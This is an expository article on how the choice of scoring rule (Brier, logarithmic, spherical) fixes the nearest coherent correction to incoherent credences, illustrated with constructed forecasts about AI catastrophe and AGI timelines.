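# How the choice of scoring rule determines the nearest coherent correction to incoherent credences

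## What it means for an AI risk forecast to be incoherent

Forecasters often give probabilities to several related claims at once, and those probabilities can contradict one another. Someone might put the chance of rain on Saturday at 60% and the chance of rain at some point over the weekend at 50%. Either number looks reasonable alone, but rain on Saturday is also rain over the weekend, so the second probability can't be lower than the first. Statisticians and philosophers call a set of probabilities like this incoherent. One way to repair it is to move to the nearest set that obeys the laws of probability. That requires a measure of how near two forecasts are, and one source of such measures is the scoring rule, a formula for grading a forecast once the outcome is known. Different scoring rules can lead to different repairs.

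### A forecaster with two clashing numbers

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a proposition, as a number from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). The best-known credence in arguments about AI is p(doom), a person's credence that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) lists values of around 20% from Elon Musk, 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Some people use "doom" to mean only extinction, and others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society, so these aren't all estimates of the same thing.

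Forecasts of AI risk can contradict each other even if they are only gut feelings, just as easily as careful estimates can, and spotting the contradiction takes no knowledge of AI. Many people doubt that such numbers mean much, and they may well be right. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who puts the figure at 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who offers one is making a wild guess. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, treats the practice as making up a number.

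AI forecasters also give timelines, which estimate when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI is, roughly, AI with human-level abilities across a broad range of cognitive work. Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, expects it within two to three years, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. A timeline becomes a credence when someone picks a date and asks how likely AGI is by then. People also set deadlines for p(doom), and when both credences have the same deadline, they can be inconsistent with each other.

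Here is a constructed example of two credences that conflict. Let D be the proposition "AI causes a catastrophe by 2040" and T the proposition "AGI exists by 2040". D is defined to cover only catastrophes that AGI causes, so D entails T. A forecaster who is worried about AI but sceptical of short timelines gives D a credence of 0.20. Later, in a conversation about timelines, the forecaster gives T a credence of 0.10.

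T is true in every future where D is true, and also in some others, where AGI arrives and nothing terrible happens. T must therefore be at least as probable as D, but this forecaster considers it half as probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) calls the broken rule "No Drop", which says that nobody should be more confident of a proposition than of something it entails. An earlier version of the entry, *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* (2011), gives the everyday example of a person who believes more strongly that a die will land on six than that it will land on an even number.

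Hardly anyone would make this mistake with a die, but it is easier to miss with AI because the two questions tend to come up separately and in different words. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found a similar pattern when they surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. They asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when every occupation would be fully automatable. The pooled answers reached 50% for all tasks in 2047, but for all occupations only in 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. Yet the pooled credence for 2047 is 50% for all tasks and between 10% and 50% for all occupations.

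This doesn't show that any single researcher is incoherent, because different people answered the two questions. Also, only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap, but suggest that it may be an effect of how they framed the questions. The gap was more than sixty years in each of their 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, so it isn't peculiar to one sample.

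### The coherent set

To say exactly which pairs of credences are acceptable, start from the ways the facts could turn out. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, and put D before T. There are three possible patterns:

- (0, 0): there is no AGI by 2040, and so no catastrophe of the relevant kind.
- (0, 1): AGI exists by 2040 without causing a catastrophe.
- (1, 1): AGI exists by 2040 and causes a catastrophe.

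The definition of D excludes the remaining combination, (1, 0).

Credences are coherent when a single probability distribution could produce them all. In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) prove an equivalent condition, which they credit to the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. Under this condition, a forecast is coherent exactly when it is a weighted average of the possible truth-value patterns, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The weights are the probabilities of the patterns.

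For D and T, this is easy to check by hand. Let a, b and c be the weights on (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). D is true only in the last pattern, so the credence in D is c. T is true in the last two, so the credence in T is b + c. The credence in T minus the credence in D is therefore b, the probability of AGI without a catastrophe, which can't be negative. Conversely, any pair in which D's credence is no higher than T's yields a legitimate set of weights. The forecaster's credences give c = 0.20, b = −0.10 and a = 0.90. These weights add up to 1, but the forecaster has implicitly given AGI without a catastrophe a probability of −10%.

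The coherent set is the collection of all coherent assignments of credences to a given list of propositions. For D and T, it can be drawn inside a square, with the credence in D running from 0 to 1 along the bottom and the credence in T running from 0 to 1 up the side. The three possible patterns are the bottom-left, top-left and top-right corners. Their weighted averages fill the triangle between those corners, and this triangle is the coherent set. It contains every point on or above the diagonal from bottom left to top right. Every point below the diagonal is incoherent, including the impossible pattern (1, 0) at the bottom-right corner and the forecaster's point, (0.20, 0.10), which lies just below the diagonal.

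Credences in the triangle can still be inaccurate. A person who gives both propositions 0.99 is coherent, and so is a person who gives both 0.01, but at least one of them is badly wrong about AI.

### Scoring rules

A scoring rule is a formula that assigns a penalty to a credence, based on whether the proposition turns out true or false. Lower scores are better here, although some authors flip the sign. Scoring rules began as a way to grade weather forecasts, and forecasting tournaments now use them on all kinds of questions. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that Good Judgement Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score. Philosophers such as Joyce, in *Accuracy and Coherence*, use scoring rules to evaluate beliefs themselves, whether or not the believer announces them or has anything at stake.

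The table gives three common scoring rules for a credence x in one proposition. The last column applies each rule to the forecaster's credences of 0.20 and 0.10, assuming AGI arrives by 2040 and causes no catastrophe, so D is false and T is true.

| Scoring rule | Penalty if true | Penalty if false | Forecaster's penalty: D + T |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brier | (1 − x)² | x² | 0.04 + 0.81 = 0.85 |
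| Logarithmic | −ln x | −ln(1 − x) | 0.223 + 2.303 = 2.526 |
| Spherical | 1 − x/√(x² + (1 − x)²) | 1 − (1 − x)/√(x² + (1 − x)²) | 0.03 + 0.89 = 0.92 |

The three totals are on different scales, so 2.526 being the largest is not informative. Penalties can be meaningfully compared only between forecasts scored under the same rule. In all three rows, most of the penalty comes from T, which the forecaster thought unlikely but which happened. The Brier and spherical penalties for a single credence never exceed 1, but the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit and is infinite for a credence of 0 in something that happens. The logarithmic rule also needs its second formula, for false propositions, because without it a forecaster could avoid any penalty by giving every proposition a credence of 1.

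The last column adds the penalties for D and T, so the score is additive, meaning that the score for the whole forecast is the sum of the scores of its separate credences. (Joyce divides the sum by the number of propositions, which makes no difference when comparing forecasts on the same list.) Under an additive score, the penalty on D depends only on the credence in D and on whether D is true, so there is no extra penalty when that credence conflicts with the credence in T. Predd and colleagues prove that incoherence still worsens a forecast's score, which is not obvious when each credence is scored separately.

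Their proof needs the scoring rule to be strictly proper, meaning that anyone with a given probability expects the lowest penalty from stating exactly that probability. In symbols, write s(1, x) for the penalty on x if the proposition is true and s(0, x) for the penalty if it is false. The rule is strictly proper when, for every probability p, the expected penalty

p · s(1, x) + (1 − p) · s(0, x)

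is lowest at x = p and nowhere else.

The forecaster's credence in D is 0.20. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty for stating x is 0.20(1 − x)² + 0.80x², which simplifies to (x − 0.20)² + 0.16. This is smallest at x = 0.20, so the forecaster does best by stating her actual credence. The same holds for any credence p under the logarithmic and spherical scores. For the logarithmic score, setting the derivative of the expected penalty to zero gives p/x = (1 − p)/(1 − x), and the only solution is x = p. For the spherical score, the expected penalty is 1 minus the length of the projection of the vector (p, 1 − p) onto the direction of (x, 1 − x). The projection is longest when the two directions coincide, so the penalty is smallest at x = p.

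It may seem simpler to charge the plain distance between the credence and the truth: 1 − x if the proposition is true, x if it is false. This is absolute error, and it isn't proper. With a credence of 0.20 in D, the expected penalty for stating x is

0.20(1 − x) + 0.80x = 0.20 + 0.60x.

A forecaster who gives catastrophe a 0.20 chance has an expected absolute error of 0.32 if they report 0.20, and of 0.20, the lowest possible, if they report 0. Given their own credence, they would therefore do best to declare catastrophe impossible. When the credence is above one half, reporting a higher number lowers the expected error. In Predd and colleagues' example, a person with a credence of 0.6 lowers their expected absolute error from 0.48 to 0.47 by announcing 0.65, while the same misreport raises their expected Brier penalty from 0.24 to 0.2425.

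Absolute error can score incoherent credences as more accurate than coherent ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* considers three propositions of which exactly one is true. Assigning 1/3 to each is coherent and gives a total absolute error of 4/3, whichever proposition is true. The total falls to 1 if each is assigned 0, although those credences are incoherent because they rule out every possibility.

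Strict propriety rules out absolute error but allows many other rules, and these can disagree about which forecaster did better. Suppose an optimist gives D 0.05 and T 0.90, while a pessimist who thinks AGI would certainly be catastrophic gives both 0.65. Both forecasts are coherent. If AGI has not arrived by 2040, the optimist has the lower Brier penalty (0.813 against 0.845), but the pessimist has the lower logarithmic penalty (2.100 against 2.354). The rankings differ because the optimist made one very confident mistake and the pessimist made two milder ones, and the logarithmic penalty rises much more steeply as confidence in a wrong answer approaches certainty. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that strictly proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even over an infinite run of forecasts.

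### Many ways back to coherence

The forecaster with 0.20 for D and 0.10 for T has to change at least one of them, but the laws of probability don't determine which one or by how much. The forecaster could lower D to 0.10, raise T to 0.20, or move both to the same number in between. All of these put the forecast on the diagonal, where AGI without a catastrophe has a probability of exactly zero, and the forecaster may not believe that either. Keeping D at 0.20 and raising T to 0.50 is also coherent. Lowering D to 0.10 halves the forecaster's p(doom), while raising T leaves p(doom) unchanged but means that AGI is more likely than the forecaster had thought.

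Ideally the forecaster would go back to the evidence and reconsider both questions. Moving to the nearest coherent forecast uses only the numbers, and its appeal is that it changes the stated opinions as little as possible. Which forecast is nearest, however, depends on how one measures change. If the size of a change is the amount by which D moves plus the amount by which T moves (city-block distance), then lowering D to 0.10, raising T to 0.20, and every way of splitting the change between them are tied at 0.10, so there is no single nearest forecast. Under straight-line distance, exactly one point on the diagonal is nearest.

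Each of these distances corresponds to a scoring rule. City-block distance from the truth is absolute error, and the square of the straight-line distance from the truth is the Brier score. Strict propriety gives a reason to reject absolute error, which also eliminates the tied repairs. But the logarithmic score, the spherical score and indefinitely many others are strictly proper too, so strict propriety doesn't favor the Brier score over them. Every additive strictly proper rule generates its own measure of the distance between forecasts. The remaining questions are whether those measures agree on where the forecaster should move and, if they don't, which measure should count.

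## Why an incoherent forecast can always be beaten

Moving to the nearest coherent forecast removes the contradiction and guarantees a better score. For the forecaster who gives D (AI causes a catastrophe by 2040) 0.20 and T (AGI exists by 2040) 0.10, the nearest coherent correction under the Brier score is 0.15 for both. The correction gets a lower Brier penalty than the original forecast whether there is no AGI by 2040, AGI arrives without causing a catastrophe, or AGI causes one. One forecast accuracy-dominates (or "dominates") another when it has the lower penalty however the facts turn out.

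Predd and colleagues prove that for every incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast dominates it, and that nothing dominates a coherent forecast. Their theorem covers every score that is additive, strictly proper and continuous (the penalty never jumps as a credence changes smoothly). The Brier, logarithmic and spherical scores all meet these conditions.

### The example under the Brier score

The table gives the Brier penalties for the forecaster's stated credences and for four coherent alternatives. The last column shows each alternative's smallest reduction in penalty across the three possible outcomes. A negative number means the alternative has a higher penalty than the stated credences in at least one outcome.

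| Credences in D and T | No AGI | AGI, no catastrophe | AGI and catastrophe | Smallest saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20 and 0.10 (stated) | 0.0500 | 0.8500 | 1.4500 | |
| 0.15 and 0.15 | 0.0450 | 0.7450 | 1.4450 | 0.0050 |
| 0.12 and 0.18 | 0.0468 | 0.6868 | 1.4468 | 0.0032 |
| 0.10 and 0.10 | 0.0200 | 0.8200 | 1.6200 | −0.1700 |
| 0.20 and 0.20 | 0.0800 | 0.6800 | 1.2800 | −0.0300 |

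The last two rows show the most obvious repairs, lowering D to match T or raising T to match D. Neither dominates the stated credences, because lowering D gives a worse score if the catastrophe happens, and raising T gives a worse score if AGI doesn't arrive. So only some coherent forecasts are guaranteed to improve on the stated credences.

It may seem odd that any forecast can do this, because under a strictly proper rule a person with a credence of 0.20 in D expects to do best by stating 0.20, and likewise for 0.10 in T. The forecaster should therefore expect to do worse by changing either number. Calculated from the forecaster's own credences, the expected penalties for the two propositions add up to 0.250 for the stated credences and 0.255 for the corrected ones.

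The stated credences imply probabilities of 0.90 for no AGI, −0.10 for AGI without a catastrophe and 0.20 for AGI with one. The correction reduces the penalty by 0.005, 0.105 and 0.005 in those three cases. Multiplying each reduction by its implied probability gives 0.0045 − 0.0105 + 0.0010 = −0.005, so the forecaster expects the correction to increase the penalty, even though it reduces the penalty in every case. This happens because the largest reduction is multiplied by the negative probability.

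### From squared error to every proper score

De Finetti proved the theorem for the Brier score and set it out in his *Theory of Probability* (1974). He already had a test for coherence based on betting, which Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane describe in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*. The test treats the forecaster's credences as prices for tickets that pay 1 if a proposition is true. An opponent sells the forecaster a ticket on D for 0.20 and buys one on T for 0.10. The forecaster is now down 0.10 and can't win it back, because whenever the ticket on D pays the forecaster 1, the forecaster owes the opponent 1 on T.

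De Finetti had misgivings about this test because a person who knows that an opponent will choose which side of each bet to take might adjust the announced prices strategically. A penalty for squared error involves no opponent, and de Finetti showed that the two tests reject exactly the same forecasts. In his geometric argument, an incoherent forecast is a point outside the coherent set, and the nearest point in that set is closer than the original forecast is to every corner that represents a possible state of the facts.

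Dennis Lindley extended the idea beyond squared error in 1982. Molinari (2023), in *Towards the Inevitability of Non-classical Probability*, gives a clear account of the result. Lindley considered a broad class of smooth additive scores, including some that aren't proper, and found that credences can escape dominance only if a certain formula turns them into probabilities. Write s′(1, x) and s′(0, x) for the slopes of the two penalties as x increases. The formula replaces each credence x by

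s′(0, x) / (s′(0, x) − s′(1, x)).

Suppose the penalty is the cube of the error, so it is (1 − x)³ if the proposition is true and x³ if it is false. The formula then becomes x²/(x² + (1 − x)²), which turns a credence of 1/3 into 0.20, because a person who thinks the proposition has a probability of 0.20 minimises their expected penalty by announcing 1/3. If exactly one of five outcomes will happen and the person thinks them equally likely, they announce 1/3 for each. These credences are incoherent because they add up to 5/3, but the formula turns them into probabilities of 0.20, which add up to 1. Under a strictly proper score the formula returns x unchanged, so the credences themselves have to be coherent. As Joyce points out, though, Lindley didn't show that a coherent forecast strictly dominates each incoherent one. Ajalloeian has recently revived Lindley's approach in *Philosophy and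 Phenomenological Research*, on the ground that arguments for coherence beg the question if they assume strict propriety.

In 1998 Joyce turned this mathematics into an argument about belief. He held that accuracy is what makes a credence good, so it is irrational to have credences that are less accurate than some alternative in every possible case. He listed conditions that any reasonable measure of inaccuracy should meet, rather than assuming strict propriety. One was that if two different forecasts are equally inaccurate, the forecast halfway between them is more accurate than either. Patrick Maher objected that Joyce's reasons supported only a weaker condition, that the halfway forecast is no less accurate than the other two. The difference matters because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Maher proved that the theorem fails for some measures that meet the weaker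 condition and all of Joyce's others.

Joyce conceded in 2009 that some of the 1998 conditions lacked a good justification, and proved a new theorem from fewer assumptions. It requires the score to be finite and continuous, and to improve whenever every credence moves closer to the truth. It also requires that no other forecast does at least as well as a coherent one in every case. The theorem doesn't assume additivity or strict propriety, but it excludes the logarithmic score, whose penalties can be infinite. Joyce proved it only for partitions (lists of propositions of which exactly one is true), but noted that it readily extends to other lists. D and T aren't a partition, since they can both be true or both be false.

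Predd and colleagues' theorem covers any finite list of propositions and includes the logarithmic score, but it assumes strict propriety. This assumption lets them keep de Finetti's geometric argument almost intact, with a different measure of distance for each score.

### How the proof works

The proof starts from de Finetti's result that the coherent forecasts are all the weighted averages of the possible truth-value patterns. For D and T, these averages form the triangle from the previous section. The proof needs only two facts about this set. It is convex, so the straight line between two coherent forecasts never leaves it, and it includes its edges, so it always has a point nearest to any given forecast.

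Next, Predd and colleagues show that every continuous, strictly proper score comes from a convex curve. Recall that s(1, x) is the penalty on a credence x if the proposition is true, and s(0, x) the penalty if it is false. Let φ(x) be minus the penalty that a person with credence x expects from stating x:

φ(x) = −x · s(1, x) − (1 − x) · s(0, x).

For the Brier score this simplifies to x² − x, which starts at 0, dips to −0.25 at x = 1/2 and returns to 0 at x = 1. The curve bends upward for every strictly proper score. When a person with credence p states x, the expected penalty is p · s(1, x) + (1 − p) · s(0, x), which for a fixed x is a straight line in p. Strict propriety means that the line for x is the lowest one at p = x and nowhere else. The lower boundary of a family of straight lines can only bend downward, and the curve is the negative of that boundary, so it bends upward.

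The score can then be read back off the curve:

s(i, x) = −φ(x) − φ′(x)(i − x),

where i is 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false, and φ′(x) is the slope of φ at x. Geometrically, draw the tangent to the curve at x and extend it to both ends of the graph. How far it lies below zero at the right-hand end is the penalty if the proposition is true, and how far it lies below zero at the left-hand end is the penalty if it is false. For the Brier score at x = 0.20, the tangent touches the curve at height −0.16 with slope −0.6. It reaches −0.64 on the right and −0.04 on the left, and the Brier penalties on a credence of 0.20 are indeed 0.64 and 0.04. The construction also works in reverse, so a suitable convex curve yields a strictly proper score. Choosing a score amounts to choosing a curve.

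The third step turns the curve into a measure of how far apart two forecasts are. For a single proposition, with a candidate credence p and a stated credence c, the measure is

φ(p) − φ(c) − φ′(c)(p − c).

Pettigrew (2020), in *Decomposing Bregman divergences*, explains this using the gap at p between the curve and its tangent at c. Since the curve bends away from its tangents, the gap is zero when p equals c and positive otherwise. Adding up the gaps for all the propositions gives the Bregman divergence between the two forecasts, written D(p, c). (This D is unrelated to the proposition D.) For the Brier score each gap is (p − c)², so the divergence is the square of the straight-line distance between the forecasts. Most Bregman divergences change when the two forecasts are swapped, so the candidate always comes first here.

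Now let the candidate be one of the truth-value patterns, w. Comparing the two formulas shows that

penalty of c when w is the case = D(w, c) + a constant,

where the constant is the penalty that a perfect forecast would get in w. It is zero for the Brier, logarithmic and spherical scores, and it never depends on c. A forecast's penalty is therefore its divergence from the truth, and dominating a forecast means being closer to every possible truth.

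The last step is to find a coherent forecast that is closer. Let π be the projection of c, which is the coherent forecast p with the smallest D(p, c). There is exactly one, because the divergence is strictly convex in its first argument. Predd and colleagues show that every truth-value pattern w satisfies

D(w, π) ≤ D(w, c) − D(π, c).

To prove it, we start at π and move a tiny fraction of the way towards w. Both points are coherent, so every point on the line between them is too. No coherent forecast has a smaller divergence from c than π does, so the divergence's initial rate of change is zero or positive. A short calculation shows that this rate is D(w, c) − D(π, c) − D(w, π). Rearranging gives the inequality.

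If c is incoherent, π differs from c and D(π, c) is greater than zero. So π is closer than c to every possible truth, by at least D(π, c), and therefore dominates c.

In the example, c is (0.20, 0.10), π is (0.15, 0.15), and D(π, c) is 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005, which matches the smallest saving in the table. For the Brier score, the inequality follows from the geometry of triangles. The lines from π to c and from π to a possible truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees, so the square on the side opposite π is at least the sum of the squares on the other two sides. The angle is exactly 90 degrees for (0, 0) and (1, 1), which lie on the same diagonal as π, so the correction saves exactly 0.005 in those cases. The angle is wider for (0, 1), where the original penalty of 0.850 is the sum of the corrected forecast's penalty of 0.745, the squared distance moved of 0.005, and an extra 0.100. Pettigrew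 proves that the equality on the diagonal holds for any Bregman divergence when one projects onto a set of forecasts that give certain propositions equal credences.

The other half of the theorem, that nothing dominates a coherent forecast, is easier to prove. Suppose that f is coherent and that some forecast g does at least as well in every possible case. Then g's expected penalty under the probabilities behind f is no higher than f's. But strict propriety means that f has a lower expected penalty under those probabilities than any other forecast, so g must be f. Without this half, the fact that every incoherent forecast can be beaten would hardly count against incoherence, since coherent forecasts might be beatable too.

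Credences of exactly 0 or 1 need separate treatment when penalties can be infinite. Suppose another forecaster gives D 0.20 and T 0, and is scored with the logarithmic rule. The only coherent forecast at a finite divergence from this one gives both propositions 0. Its penalty is lower if AGI doesn't arrive, but if AGI does arrive both forecasts get an infinite penalty, so they tie. Predd and colleagues avoid the tie by mixing in a small probability of the neglected possibilities. For example, a forecast of 0.05 for D and 0.10 for T gets a lower penalty than the original if AGI doesn't arrive (0.157 against 0.223), and a finite penalty if it does.

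### The largest guaranteed gain

So far, the projection is just one of many forecasts that dominate the original. Under the Brier score, the forecasts that beat (0.20, 0.10) in a given case lie inside the circle that is centred on the corner for that case and passes through that point. The forecasts inside all three circles form a thin lens that runs from (0.20, 0.10) across the diagonal to its mirror image, (0.10, 0.20). The pair in the third row of the table, 0.12 for D and 0.18 for T, is in the coherent half of the lens. It cuts the forecaster's p(doom) by two fifths and leaves a 6% chance of AGI without a catastrophe, yet it is certain to score better than the stated credences. If AGI arrives without a catastrophe, it also scores better than the projection.

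Some forecasts in the lens are incoherent. De Bona and Staffel (2017), in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters*, proposed measuring a forecast's incoherence by its divergence from the nearest coherent one, written D(π, c) here. They found that, for a score that is also convex, every step along the straight line from c towards π lowers both the incoherence and the penalty in every case. Going halfway in the example, to 0.175 for D and 0.125 for T, lowers the penalty by at least 0.00375, three quarters of what the full correction guarantees, and leaves an incoherence of 0.00125.

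The halfway figures add up to 0.005, which is the original incoherence. Molinari explains this match in a 2024 *Synthese* article, which proves that a forecast's degree of incoherence, or distance from coherence, equals the largest gain in accuracy that any alternative can guarantee.

The inequality from the proof shows that the projection π saves at least D(π, c) in every case, which is half of the claim. It remains to show that no other forecast can guarantee as much. Because π is coherent, it comes from a probability distribution over the possible cases, and the argument uses those probabilities. In the example, they are 0.85 for no AGI, 0 for AGI without a catastrophe and 0.15 for AGI with one.

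Take any rival forecast q, coherent or not. Its smallest saving can't be larger than its average saving, and that holds for an average taken with the probabilities behind π. This average is the expected penalty of c minus the expected penalty of q. Strict propriety makes the expected penalty lowest when q is π, and only then. So the average saving is at most

(expected penalty of c) − (expected penalty of π) = D(π, c),

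where the last equality follows from the definition of φ. Any forecast other than π has an average saving below D(π, c), and so it must save less than D(π, c) in at least one possible case.

The pair (0.12, 0.18) saves 0.0032 if there is no AGI, 0.1632 if AGI is harmless and 0.0032 if it causes a catastrophe. The probabilities behind π give harmless AGI no weight, so the pair's average saving under them is 0.85 × 0.0032 + 0.15 × 0.0032 = 0.0032. The same calculation for π, which is (0.15, 0.15), gives 0.005. No forecast can guarantee a larger saving, and only π guarantees one that large.

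Once the score is fixed, then, the projection is both the nearest coherent forecast and the only one that guarantees the largest improvement, which a forecaster might well care about. Molinari states the theorem for bounded scores, which excludes the logarithmic score, but the argument above also works for that score as long as none of the stated credences is exactly 0 or 1.

A forecaster who misses out on more guaranteed accuracy can still end up with a better score than one who misses out on less. Compare the original forecaster with someone who gives D 0.60 and T 0.10. Under the Brier score, the second forecaster's nearest correction is 0.35 for both, which guarantees an improvement of 0.125, 25 times the original forecaster's. But if AGI does cause a catastrophe, the second, more incoherent forecaster gets the better score (0.97 against 1.45) because they gave the catastrophe a much higher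 credence. Molinari finds it intuitive that missing out on a larger certain gain is a worse fault, but has no conclusive argument for this and leaves the question open.

### Where the guarantee stops

Later work has tested each of the theorem's assumptions and found that additivity is not essential. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, recounts that Pettigrew announced a version without additivity, that the proof had flaws, and that Nielsen and Pruss then found correct proofs. Pruss also replaces continuity with the weakest sufficient condition, roughly that the set of possible scores has no gaps along its outer edge.

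Dropping continuity altogether weakens the result. Predd and colleagues left this case open. Schervish and colleagues found that, under mild assumptions, every incoherent forecast still has some rival that beats it, but the rival may have to be randomised, meaning that the forecaster uses a lottery to choose what to announce. In one of their examples, no coherent forecast beats the incoherent one, so someone scored by a rule with jumps may have no coherent correction that is sure to be better.

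When the list of propositions is infinite, even a coherent forecaster can be dominated. Kelley (2022), in *On Accuracy and Coherence with Infinite Opinion Sets*, gives an example that is easy to adapt to AI timelines. For every whole number N, a forecaster gives a credence of 1/√(N + 1) to the proposition that AGI will take at least N years. These credences fall steadily from 1 towards 0 and are coherent, but they fall so slowly that the squared errors add up to infinity no matter when AGI arrives. Someone certain that it will take exactly three years gets a finite penalty in every case, and so dominates the first forecaster. This can't happen with a finite list like D and T.

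The theorem applies to one score at a time, which is a more serious limit for anyone who wants to correct a forecast. For each score, it guarantees a coherent forecast that is sure to do better by that score, but it doesn't guarantee a single forecast that is sure to do better by all of them. The philosopher Aaron Bronfman based an objection to Joyce's argument on this gap. Each score has its own curve φ, and therefore its own divergence and projection. The pair 0.15 and 0.15 guarantees the forecaster the largest gain in Brier accuracy, but the proof doesn't require the projection for the logarithmic score to be the same pair.

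## How Brier and logarithmic scoring arrive at different corrections

The logarithmic score moves the forecaster's credences of 0.20 in D (catastrophe) and 0.10 in T (AGI) to 1/7 each, or about 0.143, whereas the Brier score moves both to 0.15. This difference of less than one percentage point hardly matters, but its cause is systematic. With other credences, the same cause can give a forecaster a p(doom) of 5% under one score and 1% under the other.

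### Two credences that have to meet

Whichever score is used, the nearest coherent forecast gives D and T the same credence. The stated credences lie below the diagonal of the square. The divergence falls all the way along a straight line from any forecast above the diagonal to the stated credences, and the line reaches the diagonal before it leaves the coherent set. Every forecast above the diagonal is therefore farther away than some forecast on it, so we only need to find a single number x, the credence that D and T will share.

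In terms of the score's curve φ and its slope φ′, the divergence of the pair (x, x) from the stated credences is

φ(x) − φ(0.20) − φ′(0.20)(x − 0.20) + φ(x) − φ(0.10) − φ′(0.10)(x − 0.10).

As x increases, this total changes at the rate 2φ′(x) − φ′(0.20) − φ′(0.10). At the minimum the rate is zero, which gives

φ′(x) = (φ′(0.20) + φ′(0.10)) / 2.

The slope at the corrected credence is the average of the slopes at the two stated credences. This rule holds for any two credences that must be equal. Each score has its own slope formula, so each averages the credences differently.

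| Score or divergence | Slope φ′(x) | Kind of average | Correction of 0.20 and 0.10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brier | 2x − 1 | arithmetic mean | 0.150 |
| Logarithmic | ln(x/(1 − x)) | mean of the log-odds | 0.143 |
| Generalized KL | ln x | geometric mean | 0.141 |
| Spherical | (2x − 1)/√(x² + (1 − x)²) | no common name | 0.153 |

The logarithmic row is easiest to follow in odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A credence of 0.20 is odds of 1 to 4, and 0.10 is odds of 1 to 9. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so averaging them amounts to taking the geometric mean of the odds, the square root of 1/4 × 1/9. That is 1/6, and odds of 1 to 6 are a probability of 1/7. The generalized KL row takes the geometric mean of the credences themselves, √(0.20 × 0.10), which happens to be close. (KL stands for Kullback and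 Leibler, and the two KL divergences are compared below.)

The slope φ′(x) also equals the penalty for stating x if the proposition is false minus the penalty if it is true. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty for a credence of 0.20 is 0.223 if the proposition is false and 1.609 if it is true, a difference of −1.386. For a credence of 0.10, the difference is −2.197. The average of the two differences is −1.792, the logarithm of 1/6.

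The Brier correction preserves the sum of the credences in D and T, while the logarithmic correction preserves the sum of their log odds. Each correction therefore lowers the penalty by the same amount whether D and T are both false or both true. Under the logarithmic score, that reduction is 0.020, compared with 0.426 if AGI arrives without causing a catastrophe.

The same averages turn up when several people estimate one probability. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, imagine a meteorologist whose three weather models put the chance of a hurricane hitting Miami at 10%, 25% and 70%. They propose combining the forecasts by averaging φ′ for the score that will be used to grade the meteorologist. That gives 35% for the Brier score and about 31% for the logarithmic score. They prove that someone who pays experts by a score,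 and is paid by the same score, gets the largest guaranteed profit by averaging this way. The profit is the same whatever happens, just as the forecaster's saving is the same whether D and T are both true or both false.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that both scores are very widely used, but that people combine forecasts far more often with the arithmetic mean than with the logarithmic method. Some people who grade forecasts with the logarithmic score may therefore be averaging them in the way that suits the Brier score.

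### Credences that have to add up to 1

D and T have to meet because one entails the other. On a partition, where exactly one proposition is true, the credences have to add up to 1 instead. Suppose we change the credence in one proposition from c to p. The total divergence then rises at the rate φ′(p) − φ′(c) as p increases. If this rate were higher for one proposition than for another, we could lower the total by shifting a little probability from the first to the second. At the nearest coherent forecast the rates must therefore all be equal, so

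φ′(p) = φ′(c) + K

for every proposition, with the same constant K throughout. (Credences that reach zero are an exception.) The Brier score has a slope of 2x − 1, so it adds the same amount to each credence. Generalized KL has a slope of ln x, so it multiplies each credence by the same factor, which amounts to dividing by the total. The logarithmic score shifts every credence by the same amount of log-odds, or in other words multiplies all the odds by the same factor.

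Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, illustrates the first two of these formulas with a flu expert, Amira. She gives a credence of 0.5 to the claim that the next flu pandemic will occur in 2019 and 0.1 to its negation. Her credences add up to 0.6, which is 0.4 short of the 1 that coherence requires. The Brier correction adds half of this shortfall to each credence, giving 0.70 and 0.30. The generalized KL correction divides each credence by 0.6, giving 0.83 and 0.17.

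Amira's odds are 1 to 1 on the claim and 1 to 9 on its negation. Coherence requires the two odds to be reciprocals, and the logarithmic score's correction triples both, to 3 to 1 and 1 to 3. Her corrected credences are therefore 0.75 and 0.25.

The table adds Benito and a constructed third expert whose credences add up to more than 1.

| Stated credences | Brier | Logarithmic | Generalized KL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
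| 0.5 and 0.1 (Amira) | 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.83 and 0.17 |
| 0.2 and 0.6 (Benito) | 0.30 and 0.70 | 0.29 and 0.71 | 0.25 and 0.75 |
| 0.9 and 0.5 (third expert) | 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.64 and 0.36 |

The blog post *A little more on aggregating incoherent credences* gives formulas from which the Brier and generalized KL columns can be calculated. To correct the credence in a claim, the Brier formula subtracts the credence in its negation, halves the result and adds one half. The generalized KL formula divides the credence in the claim by the sum of the two credences.

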